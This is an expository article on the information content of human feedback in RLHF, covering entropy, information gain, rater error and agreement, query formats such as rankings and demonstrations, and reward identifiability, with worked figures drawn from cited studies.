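# How much information human feedback carries, and when a predictable source stops teaching an AI

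## Surprise, information and three meanings of "predictable"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when a goal is easier to recognise than to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for example, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Collecting judgements takes time and money, so it matters how much a model can learn from each. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), provides a way to measure this. A message carries no information if the receiver already knew its content, and by the same reasoning a judgement that the learner could predict with certainty should teach it nothing. Whether a predictable rater can still teach a model depends on the learner and on the kind of predictability.

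### How models learn from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons, in which a rater (a person or a stand-in for one) reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The language model being trained in this final step is called the policy, and it is in effect a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. For InstructGPT, an early model, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the final step.

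Fitting a reward model requires some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores r into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a gap of 4.6 gives about 0.99. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The probability never reaches 1, however large the gap, which suits the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth as the labels in a mathematical dataset are. People make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, about questions that may be ambiguous, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

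For mathematics and computer code, a program can often mark the answer instead, by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a variant of RLHF that avoids expensive human preference signals. The policy gets its reward directly from the program, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so training needs no reward model. Many developers use both methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, by Lambert's account, with automatic checking on about 10,000 prompts.

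### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to it:

surprise = −log₂ p

The unit is the bit. *Information Theory* (2018), a tutorial, uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads then brings 0.15 bits of surprise and tails 3.32. Before the toss nobody knows which of the two is coming, but one can work out the average, with each surprise weighted by its probability: 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. This average is the entropy. For a question with two possible answers it is

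H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and it never exceeds 1 bit.

| Probability of the expected answer | Surprise if it comes (bits) | Surprise if the other comes (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Entropy falls slowly at first as a learner becomes more certain. A learner who is 90% sure of a rater's answer still has nearly half a bit of uncertainty. At 99%, the contrary answer is very surprising, but it is so rare that the average surprise is small.

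Surprise at raters' choices is also what reward-model training minimises. The standard loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gave to the rater's actual choice. This is the surprise of that choice, measured in natural logarithms, so the unit differs by a constant factor.

An observation can be highly surprising without teaching the observer anything. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each landing point is improbable, so the formula assigns it high surprise, but an observer who already understands the board learns nothing from any throw.

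### Information gain and rater noise

Suppose two raters must say whether answer A is better than answer B. One tosses a fair coin and reports the result. The other has a firm view and will state it, but the learner doesn't know what it is. In both cases the learner gives each possible reply a probability of 0.5, so the reply has an entropy of 1 bit, and by that measure the two raters are equally hard to predict. But the second rater's reply reveals that rater's view completely, whereas the coin-tosser's reply gives the learner no information about which answer is better.

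The quantity that separates them is information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about what it wants to know. Write θ for the rater's preferences and y for the reply. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from the direct definition:

information gain = H(θ) − expected H(θ after seeing y)

This is awkward to compute, since θ may stand for millions of parameters. But the quantity is a mutual information, and mutual information is symmetric: the reply tells the learner exactly as much about the preferences as the preferences would tell it about the reply. So one can turn the formula round and work with the reply, which has only two values:

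information gain = H(y) − expected H(y given θ)

The first term is the entropy of the reply given what the learner knows now. The second is rater noise, the entropy that would remain if the learner knew everything about the rater's preferences. The difference is model uncertainty, the learner's uncertainty about the preferences themselves. For the coin-tosser, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the rater with a firm view, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no reply can carry.

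Other methods in which a learner asks people questions use the same subtraction. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) applies it to comparisons between stretches of an agent's behaviour, and *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies it to an expert's answers about which variables cause which, subtracting the expert's own noise.

A real learner may not know which kind of rater it has. Suppose it considers the coin-tosser and the rater with a firm view equally likely. The first reply again has an entropy of 1 bit. Half a bit of that is expected noise, and the other half is gain, all of it about what the view is, if there is one. If the first reply is "A" and the learner repeats the question, it expects another "A" with probability 0.75. The second reply then has an entropy of 0.81 bits and expected noise of 0.5 bits, so the gain is 0.31 bits. All of this gain is about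 which rater is answering, because a "B" would reveal the coin-tosser. Repeating a question is therefore useful for finding out whether a rater is consistent, but teaches the learner nothing once it knows that the rater is.

How much of the uncertainty counts as noise depends on what the learner can take into account. If two raters hold firm and opposite views and their replies arrive without names, the pooled data look like coin tosses. With names attached, the same data show two preferences, each learnable from one reply. The amount of noise also depends on what the developers assume. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early demonstration of the method on video games and simulated robots, assumes that the human answers at random 10% of the time. On a two-way choice, this caps the predicted probability at 0.95, so the model treats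 every reply as having at least 0.29 bits of noise, however careful the actual human is.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes a general version of this objection. ("Aleatoric" and "epistemic" are the field's usual words for noise and for model uncertainty.) Both terms of the subtraction come from the learner's current beliefs, which may not match the process that produces the data. With limited data, the noise term is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimate can be badly off. So although the split is mathematically exact for the learner's model, it describes the rater only as accurately as that model does.

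More answers do not always reduce model uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with one hidden bit and two kinds of question. Labels for the first kind are fair coin tosses whatever the hidden bit is, and labels for the second kind equal the hidden bit. If all the training data come from the first kind, the learner's uncertainty about the hidden bit is still exactly one bit after a million labels, though a single label of the second kind would remove it. None of this uncertainty is noise, because knowing the hidden bit would eliminate it. If one question in a thousand is of the second kind, the learner should expect to wait about a thousand labels for the first useful one. Similarly, an AI can receive any amount of feedback from a rater without learning a firm view that nobody asks the rater about.

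### Prediction error

Many learning rules use a simpler quantity than surprise, the prediction error:

prediction error = outcome received − outcome expected

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a learner who expects a pass with probability 0.9 has a prediction error of +0.1 after a pass and −0.9 after a fail. If that probability is correct, the errors cancel over many trials, so the natural measure of their size is the average squared error, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a pass. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so it shrinks along with the entropy. The link between prediction error and surprise is even closer for outcomes on a continuous scale. Wang and colleagues note that if the learner expects a bell curve around some mean, surprise is proportional to the squared prediction error.

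Prediction error differs from information gain in two ways. First, it has a sign, so a learner can use it to decide whether to do more or less of something, whereas information gain is only an amount. Second, it does not separate noise from model uncertainty. If a marker gives 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, a learner that predicts 0.5 will always see an error of +0.5 or −0.5, and if it reacts to every error, it will keep adjusting when there is nothing left to learn.

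Psychologists based the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a theory of animal conditioning, on prediction error. Language model training uses a closely related quantity called the advantage, which is the reward an output earned minus a baseline, the expected reward. Lambert defines it as the return minus the value function's estimate of that return.

### Two learners

Feedback training involves two learning problems, and Christiano and colleagues used a separate neural network for each. One network, the reward predictor, was trained on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The other, the policy, practised the task and was trained to increase its predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time in total, so for nearly all of the policy's practice the only scores came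 from the reward predictor.

The reward predictor is trained to infer what the rater wants, so information gain is the right measure of how much a comparison can help it. Finding out that raters dislike a certain move is worth as many bits as finding out that they like one. The policy is trained to change its behaviour to score higher, which requires some of its outputs to score better than others. These differences can be necessary even when the scoring rule is fully known, just as a student can know exactly how an examiner marks and still write poor essays.

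A single network can do both of these tasks, as it does in direct alignment algorithms, which Lambert also covers. These algorithms update the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Three things "predictable" can mean

A rater's answer is *foreseeable* if the learner gives it a probability close to 1 before it arrives. The measure is the entropy of the answer, which depends on the learner as much as on the rater. A reward model that has already fitted 100,000 of a person's comparisons may easily predict answers that a new model can't.

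A rater may be *consistent*, giving the same answer whenever the same question comes up. Rater noise measures this kind of predictability and is zero when the rater is consistent. Entropy can't be lower than the noise, so if an answer is fully foreseeable, the rater must be consistent on that question. But a consistent rater's answer may still be hard to foresee, as with the rater who had a firm but unknown view.

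Or the reward may be *uniform*, meaning that every output the policy is likely to produce for a prompt earns the same reward. Reward variance measures the spread of the reward across those outputs, and it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If a rater gives every essay seven out of ten, the reward is uniform even if a newcomer could not have predicted the seven. The reward is also uniform when a checker that perfectly distinguishes correct proofs from incorrect ones grades attempts at a hard proof that are all wrong.

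The three meanings of "predictable" differ most clearly when a policy gets an arithmetic problem right half the time and the learner could imitate the checker without error. The checker is consistent, and its mark is foreseeable once an output exists, so the mark then has zero entropy. Before the policy answers, the mark has one bit of entropy, because nobody yet knows which answer the policy will give. The reward also varies across outputs as much as a pass-or-fail mark can. Whether there is anything left to learn depends on the learner. The seven cases below examine which kind of predictability stops which kind of learning, beginning with a rater who makes mistakes.

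## A rater who sometimes errs: the bits in one comparison

Suppose one of two answers is better, and a rater usually picks it but picks the other with probability e. In information theory, the rater is a noisy channel. The message is which answer is better, and the learner receives only the rater's choice.

For a learner with no idea which answer is better, the reply has an entropy of 1 bit. Rater noise, here the uncertainty about whether the rater slips, takes away H(e):

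information gain = 1 − H(e)

| Error rate e | How often two such raters agree | Most that one comparison can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.12 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

Even a small error rate removes much of the information in a reply. Nearly half is lost when the rater is right 90% of the time, and nearly three quarters when the rater is right 80% of the time. As the error rate rises above 50%, the information increases again, because a learner who knew that a rater was always wrong could reverse every reply.

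These figures are upper limits because they assume a learner with no prior opinion. If the learner is already 90% sure that A is better, a rater who errs 10% of the time provides 0.21 bits instead of 0.53.

### From agreement to error

Developers usually can't observe e, because they ask people to judge precisely where they have no answer key. But they can give the same comparison to two raters and count how often they agree. If both err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

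agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time. If they err independently and at the same rate e, then e is about 16%. Both are right in 70.4% of comparisons and both are wrong in 2.6%. A single comparison by one rater therefore carries at most 1 − H(0.161) = 0.36 bits, where H is the binary entropy function.

The 27% disagreement rate is the chance that exactly one of two people erred, which is nearly twice the chance that a given person did. Using 0.27 as the error rate in the formula gives 0.16 bits, less than half the correct figure.

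The figure of 0.36 bits assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the same agreement rate can correspond to quite different amounts of information. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, with raters agreeing 96% of the time, and the other half are so hard that raters guess. Overall agreement is still 73%. If the learner can tell the two kinds apart, it gets 0.86 bits from each easy comparison and nothing from each hard one, an average of 0.43. If it can't, it has only the raters' average error rate, 26%, and gets 0.17 bits per comparison.

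### How often raters agree

Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that raters answer at random 10% of the time. At that rate, two raters would agree about 90% of the time on even the clearest comparison. Measured agreement is mostly lower. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data, reports close to 80% agreement among human raters on 300 samples and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. On the assumptions above, that range corresponds to 0.15 to 0.40 bits per comparison, and 80% corresponds to 0.49 bits.

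The figure can be higher for images. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters each compared the same 400 pairs of generated images and could declare a tie. When two raters both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time, which implies an error rate of 9% and a ceiling of 0.57 bits. With ties counted as a third answer, the raters' Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 83.8% excludes image pairs that either rater called a tie, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

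Ties can change an agreement rate a great deal. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), an evaluation of machine-generated research ideas, found that human raters gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases but avoided contradicting each other in 90.0%. Most disagreements were between a rater who saw a difference and one who didn't. The 90% can't go into the formula either, because it counts every case in which at least one rater called a tie. When both raters chose a side, they agreed at most 81% of the time, and less if any of the identical verdicts were shared ties.

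Raters can disagree even when a comparison has a right answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes its comparison task as objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste. Three raters labeled the same 100 comparisons, choosing from four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. Kappa was 0.71, well above the figure for the images, but the raters disagreed on 30 of the comparisons.

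All of these conversions from agreement to error assume that raters err independently. If raters share a misconception, they will agree on wrong answers, and the calculation will overstate their accuracy. This is a particular worry with language models as raters. In *TaP* they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and in *Distill, Debate, Discover* two of them gave identical verdicts in 82.0% of cases, compared with 44.0% for people. The higher agreement could mean that the models are more accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

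### Disagreement that is not error

So far we have assumed that one answer is better for everybody. Now suppose that 84% of people prefer A, 16% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people picked at random still agree 73% of the time, as before, so we can't distinguish error from taste by the agreement rate alone.

When raters have different preferences rather than making errors, one person's reply still carries at most 0.36 bits about which answer the majority prefers, if the learner doesn't already know. But the reply also reveals that person's own preference completely, which is 1 bit. The remaining 0.64 bits are about whether this person agrees with the majority. A developer who wants one reward model for everybody has to treat them as noise, while one who wants to serve each user differently can use them.

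Papers treat disagreement between raters either as error or as something to learn. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 raters. *ResponseRank* trains on one judgement per comparison, drawn at random to imitate ordinary RLHF data, and tests against the majority vote, so the test counts any dissenter as mistaken. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a model to predict the fraction of raters who prefer each answer. If 84% prefer A, the correct prediction is 0.84. Estimating that fraction requires several judgements per comparison, and one of the datasets the paper draws on has only one rater for most comparisons.

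One way to separate error from differences in taste is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, did this with ten participants after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Differences in taste between people can't explain the changes in the other 32%. If each participant had a fixed preference and made errors independently on the two occasions, the error rate would be 20%, and a reply would carry at most 0.28 bits even about the participant's own preference.

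Participants were more consistent when they had felt more strongly. When they first said that one answer was "much better", they chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, which corresponds to 0.38 bits. For "slightly better" the figure was 58.6%, or 0.13 bits. Noise can therefore reveal the strength of a preference, which becomes important for a rater who never errs. The study used only the "much better" comparisons to test its models. The sample is small, and the "slightly better" figure is 17 out of 29, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Some participants may also have changed their minds in three days, which is not an error but looks the same in the data.

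Some replies may express no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using a rater's inconsistency as a sign of this, and finds that inconsistency varies between domains and affects the result of combining raters' answers. When a rater has no view on a comparison, e doesn't apply, because there is no true preference to get wrong. The reply is then like the coin-tosser's, and averaging many such replies gives a precise estimate of the odds of each answer but reveals no preference.

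### Bits per query and per second

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) gives the 1-bit limit on a comparison as one reason to collect ratings instead. A five-point rating can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Ratings can also show that both answers are bad, which a comparison can't.

Rankings can carry more information. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, used three kinds of query to teach a computer to tell positive words from negative ones. In the simplest, the rater labels one word as positive or negative. In the second, the rater picks the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and labels it. In the third, the rater orders the whole list and marks where the positive words end.

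For a list of four, the third query has 4! = 24 possible orders and five possible places for the mark, which gives 120 outcomes and a ceiling of log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. The paper's summary table gives the same formula but states the result as about 4.3 bits, which is enough to distinguish only 20 outcomes. The learning results agree better with 6.9 bits. Reaching 75% accuracy took 6.9 times as many labels as rankings, and 2.8 times as many labels as picks. These ratios are close to the ratios of the ceilings.

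| Query | Possible replies | Ceiling (bits) | Seconds per query | Ceiling per second (bits) | Queries to 75% accuracy | Rater time to 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 8 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.46 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 120 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 0.40 | 191 | 55 minutes |

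The last column gives total time, the number of queries multiplied by the seconds each takes, and on this measure ranking is much less impressive. It needs 85% fewer queries than labelling but saves only 42% of the time, slightly less than picking does. With the erroneous 4.3 bits, ranking would have looked worse still, at 0.25 bits per second, hardly better than a label. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated the information per second for different list lengths. For ranking, it kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered, but for picking it peaked at three. Choosing queries to maximise information per second cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels.

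The times come from real people, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. For the learning runs, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated raters by drawing replies from the spread of human scores for each word. Each extra item in a list also adds less when the rater is noisier, because items with similar scores end up in a nearly random order.

It isn't clear how far the timings apply to language model answers, which take much longer to read than single words. If reading takes most of the time, bits per answer read may be a better guide. A comparison yields at most half a bit per answer, a ranking of four answers (without a boundary) at most 1.1 bits, and a five-point rating at most 2.3 bits.

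But this count ignores that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality by both methods. Each expert's average rating on the five-point scale fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and one expert gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. So some of the information in a rating is about the rater's habits. Comparisons produced rankings closer to the group consensus, with correlations between 0.777 and 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. A learner can recover some of the lost information by estimating each rater's habits, but it needs data to do so.

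A demonstration can carry many more bits than a comparison. If a person shows a robot a route of ten moves, each in one of four directions, there are 4¹⁰ possible routes, so the demonstration carries at most 20 bits. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations with other formats in simulated grid worlds by measuring the volume of reward functions that remained consistent with the feedback. If all reward functions were equally likely at the start, each halving of this volume is one bit.

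With five queries of each type, demonstrations shrank the volume most. A demonstration implies that every move shown was at least as good as every alternative, whereas a comparison, a correction (an improved version of something the robot did) or an emergency stop each adds a single constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons shrank the volume most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. The order changes because comparisons can eventually rank everything, while a demonstration compares the best behaviour only with alternatives from the same starting point and doesn't show which of two bad routes is worse. Larian and colleagues assumed that teachers make no errors, and their simulations didn't measure human time, so a demonstration's advantage per query might disappear when measured in bits per second.

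Written critiques are the hardest to put on this scale. A rater who names one of 16 equally likely faults, and which of 20 sentences contains it, conveys up to 8.3 bits. But a learner can get information about preferences from those words only if it has a model of how likely a person with given preferences is to write them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) supplies such models for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and combines all four to infer one reward function. Its method would accept any other format that has such a model. With a poor model of free text, the learner would treat phrasing as evidence of preference, or lose most of what the critic meant.

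### Does human error set a permanent floor?

If each comparison loses information, a model trained on comparisons may never become fully accurate. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) argues similarly in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* that any learner that depends on human supervision keeps a minimum error relative to the true goal, which no increase in model size, data or computing power can remove. He divides this minimum error into three parts: annotation noise, distorted preferences, and meaning lost when people compress what they know into a label.

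The main theorem rests on three assumptions, along with some technical conditions:

1. Everything the learner finds out about the true goal comes through human supervision.
2. With enough data, training finds a model that fits the human signal as well as possible.
3. The models that fit the human signal best are not the models that are best by the true goal. Even the best of them falls short by some positive amount, γ.

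The conclusion that the model will fall short by at least γ follows, but almost all of it is already in the third assumption. The proof adds only that training converges to the models that assumption 3 describes. So whether a type of human error creates a minimum shortfall depends on whether it satisfies assumption 3.

Independent errors do not. Let R be the fraction of comparisons on which a model is truly wrong, and suppose that raters flip the correct label with probability e regardless of the content. The model disagrees with a label when the model is right and the rater wrong, or the reverse:

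disagreement with labels = (1 − R)e + R(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)R

As long as e is below 0.5, this rises with R, so the model that disagrees least with the raters is also wrong least often. If e is 16%, a model that is never wrong still disagrees with 16% of the labels, so rater mistakes put a floor under measured error but not under true error. The same holds for numerical ratings scored by squared error, where noise that averages to zero adds a constant to every model's score and leaves their order unchanged. Rodriguez Dominguez defines the noise term as averaging to zero, so by his definition it shouldn't contribute to a floor on true error.

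Noise makes learning slower and more expensive, but more data can compensate for it. If raters err independently 16% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is wrong 6.9% of the time, a vote of five 3.2%, and a vote of seven 1.5%. A reward model can also compensate for noise without repeated questions, by pooling evidence from many similar comparisons.

The paper also uses information theory to derive a lower bound on error. A learner can't know more about the goal than the human signal contains, so if the signal contains too little, some error must remain. This limit applies to the feedback as a whole rather than to any single reply, because information from independent replies adds up. One reply carrying 0.36 bits can't settle a yes-or-no question, but enough such replies can.

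Another of the theorems is too strong as stated. It says that if human bias varies at all between policies, the policy that people rate highest must be worse than the best one. That is true only if the bias changes which policy people rate highest. If raters saw every policy as exactly twice as good or as bad as it is, their bias would vary between policies, but they would still rate the best policy highest.

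Some errors do create a floor. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, voting reinforces the mistake, and a model trained on more data learns it more precisely. A model can also learn to predict such repeated errors. In other cases, raters may be unable to tell a sound proof from a flawed one, so e is 0.5 and their replies carry no information, however many are collected. The theorem applies in both cases, and it is sensible to use a source of information other than the same kind of rater, as the theorem suggests.

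The experiments do little to establish how large a floor is in practice. On real preference data, reward models trained only on human labels picked the human-preferred answer in 39.9% to 44.1% of test comparisons, and adding scores from a language model raised the best results to between 44.0% and 46.5%. All of these are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so reversing the models' choices would have improved them. This suggests a problem with the set-up more than a limit on human feedback. Accuracy was also still rising with more data, from 34.9% with 2,000 training pairs to 45.7% with 16,000 for one model. At 8,000 pairs, all three models did slightly better with human labels alone than with the mixture.

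On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human-only score ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Accuracy reached 100% as the weight shifted to a second signal, but this was guaranteed because that signal was whether the answer matched the answer key.

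## A rater who never errs: order without strength

For a learner with no prior opinion, a rater who never errs settles which of two answers is better in a single reply. But the reply is the same whether the better answer is slightly better or far better. A noisy rater gives some of this away, because people slip more often when two answers are close in value. To measure how much, we can add a parameter b to the Bradley-Terry formula:

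P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b d))

Here d is the value of A minus the value of B, and b is the rater's consistency. At b = 0 the rater guesses, and as b grows the rater comes closer to always picking the better answer. Setting b = 1 gives the original formula.

### What a rater's slips reveal

Fisher information measures how sensitive the probability of the data is to an unknown quantity. If a small change in d would noticeably change how often the rater picks A, the Fisher information is high and we can estimate d precisely from the observed frequency. After n independent comparisons, the standard error of a good estimate of d is about 1/√(n × Fisher information).

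To derive it, write y = 1 if the rater picks A and y = 0 if the rater picks B. The log-probability of the reply is y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P). Since P changes with d at the rate b P(1 − P), the log-probability changes at the rate b(y − P), which is b times the prediction error. Fisher information is the average square of this rate, and (y − P)² averages P(1 − P), so

Fisher information about d = b² P(1 − P)

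The table works this out for two answers that differ in value by 1.

| Consistency b | How often the rater picks the better answer | Most a reply can carry about which is better (bits) | Fisher information about d | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.59 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.166 | 600 |
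| 10 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

As the rater becomes more consistent, the replies carry more information about the order of the answers, but information about strength peaks when the rater is right about 92% of the time, then falls sharply. At b = 10, the rater errs about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the estimate of d would depend on a single error, and the formula for the standard error is only a rough guide. If the rater never errs, every positive value of d fits the replies equally well.

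This depends on the size of the gap. If d is 0.1 instead of 1, the rater with b = 10 is right only 73% of the time, and the Fisher information is 19.7. A very consistent rater is therefore excellent for measuring small differences but nearly useless for measuring large ones.

Because the formula contains only the product of b and d, slip rates alone can't distinguish a careful rater who sees small differences from a careless one who sees large differences. The learner has to get b from another source.

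### When order is not enough

A learner needs only the order of several known answers to pick the best one. Strength of preference matters when outcomes depend on chance or when rewards add up over several steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win is worth only 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should decline. A rater who compares outcomes and never errs ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons don't reveal which action is better.

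Knox and colleagues also construct an example with no randomness. Suppose an agent can quit for a penalty of 10 or finish a job in two steps. Finishing is better if each step carries a penalty of 4, and quitting is better if each carries a penalty of 6. But a rater who compares single steps prefers a finishing step to quitting in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10.

These are failures of identifiability. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every alternative that leads to different best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given various kinds of data. If a rater follows the choice formula above and the learner knows b, unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour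 determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. If the rater never errs, doubling every reward leaves all the replies the same. In some environments, so does any other change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero.

Even a noisy rater's choices don't always determine the best behaviour. If the rater compares only stretches of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the choice probabilities, but it can change the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues point out that an agent should reach its goal quickly if each step gives a reward of −1, but should never reach it if each step gives +1. The stronger result of Skalse and colleagues avoids this problem because it allows comparisons of unequal length, including a single step against no step.

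Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions more than outcomes. They define the regret of a stretch of behaviour as how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When the win is worth 11, a rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble to the safe action even if the gamble loses, so the replies identify the best action even when they contain no noise. This relies on the strong assumption that raters recognise the best decision when they see it, which is least likely where they lack expertise. In a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted the choices of people recruited online better than the sum of rewards did.

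### Asking for strength with graded comparisons

A perfectly consistent rater can also reveal the strength of its preferences by answering a series of questions about gambles. Each question offers a choice between answer A for certain and a gamble that gives the best answer with probability p and the worst otherwise. The rater takes A when p is low and the gamble when p is high. If the rater goes by expected value, the p at which the choice switches is the value of A on a scale where the worst answer is 0 and the best is 1. Each reply can halve the range in which the switch must lie, so seven questions locate it to within 0.01. Consistency helps here because a single wrong reply sends the search into the wrong half.

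Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that error-free preferences between gambles determine the reward function, except for its scale and any changes that don't affect which policy is best.

Economists use a similar method, the multiple price list, in which one amount changes from row to row and the respondent chooses in each row. The weak point is the assumption that people answer such questions with the same preferences they use in ordinary choices. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues reanalysed a set of experiments. In about 70% to 80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing directly between two options than when valuing them. Much of this could be noise, since 80% to 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences once the researchers allowed for noise and for differences between people.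 But a more powerful analysis, which linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and assumed normal distributions, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The discrepancies had no consistent direction overall, so a developer couldn't remove them with one general correction.

### Irrational people can be more informative

Noise is only one kind of irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied eight, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They simulated people because a real person's reward function is unknown, so inferences about it can't be checked. A robot observed each simulated person acting in one of 20 small random environments and inferred which of 64 reward functions the person had, starting from 6 bits of uncertainty. The researchers gave the robot the exact type and degree of the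 person's irrationality.

For every type except a distorted valuation of gains and losses, seven of the eight, at least one setting let the robot infer the reward better than it could from a rational person. After 30 observed steps, optimism gave the best results, followed by the sense of control and then choice noise with b = 10. This ranking uses the best setting of each type, and many other settings made inference worse.

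A driving simulation with four possible reward functions shows why. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so their behaviour carried less than 0.01 of the possible 2 bits. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour carried 1.00 bits. Planning five steps ahead gave 0.81 bits. These last two amounts are consistent with the four reward functions splitting evenly between the two manoeuvres at three steps and three to one at five.

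Chan and colleagues also prove that rational behaviour can carry no information about the reward while noisy behaviour identifies it completely. Suppose that action A is better than action B under every candidate reward function, but by different amounts. A rational person always chooses A, while a noisy person chooses A with a different probability under each candidate, so the probability reveals the reward. The theorem assumes that the learner knows this probability exactly, but a real learner has to estimate it from choices and can need thousands of them.

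The benefit also disappears if the robot has the wrong model of the person. When it assumed ordinary choice noise but the person had a different bias, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away, and the robot concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more. But in many cases, a model with the right type of irrationality and the wrong degree still gave better inferences than one that assumed ordinary noise.

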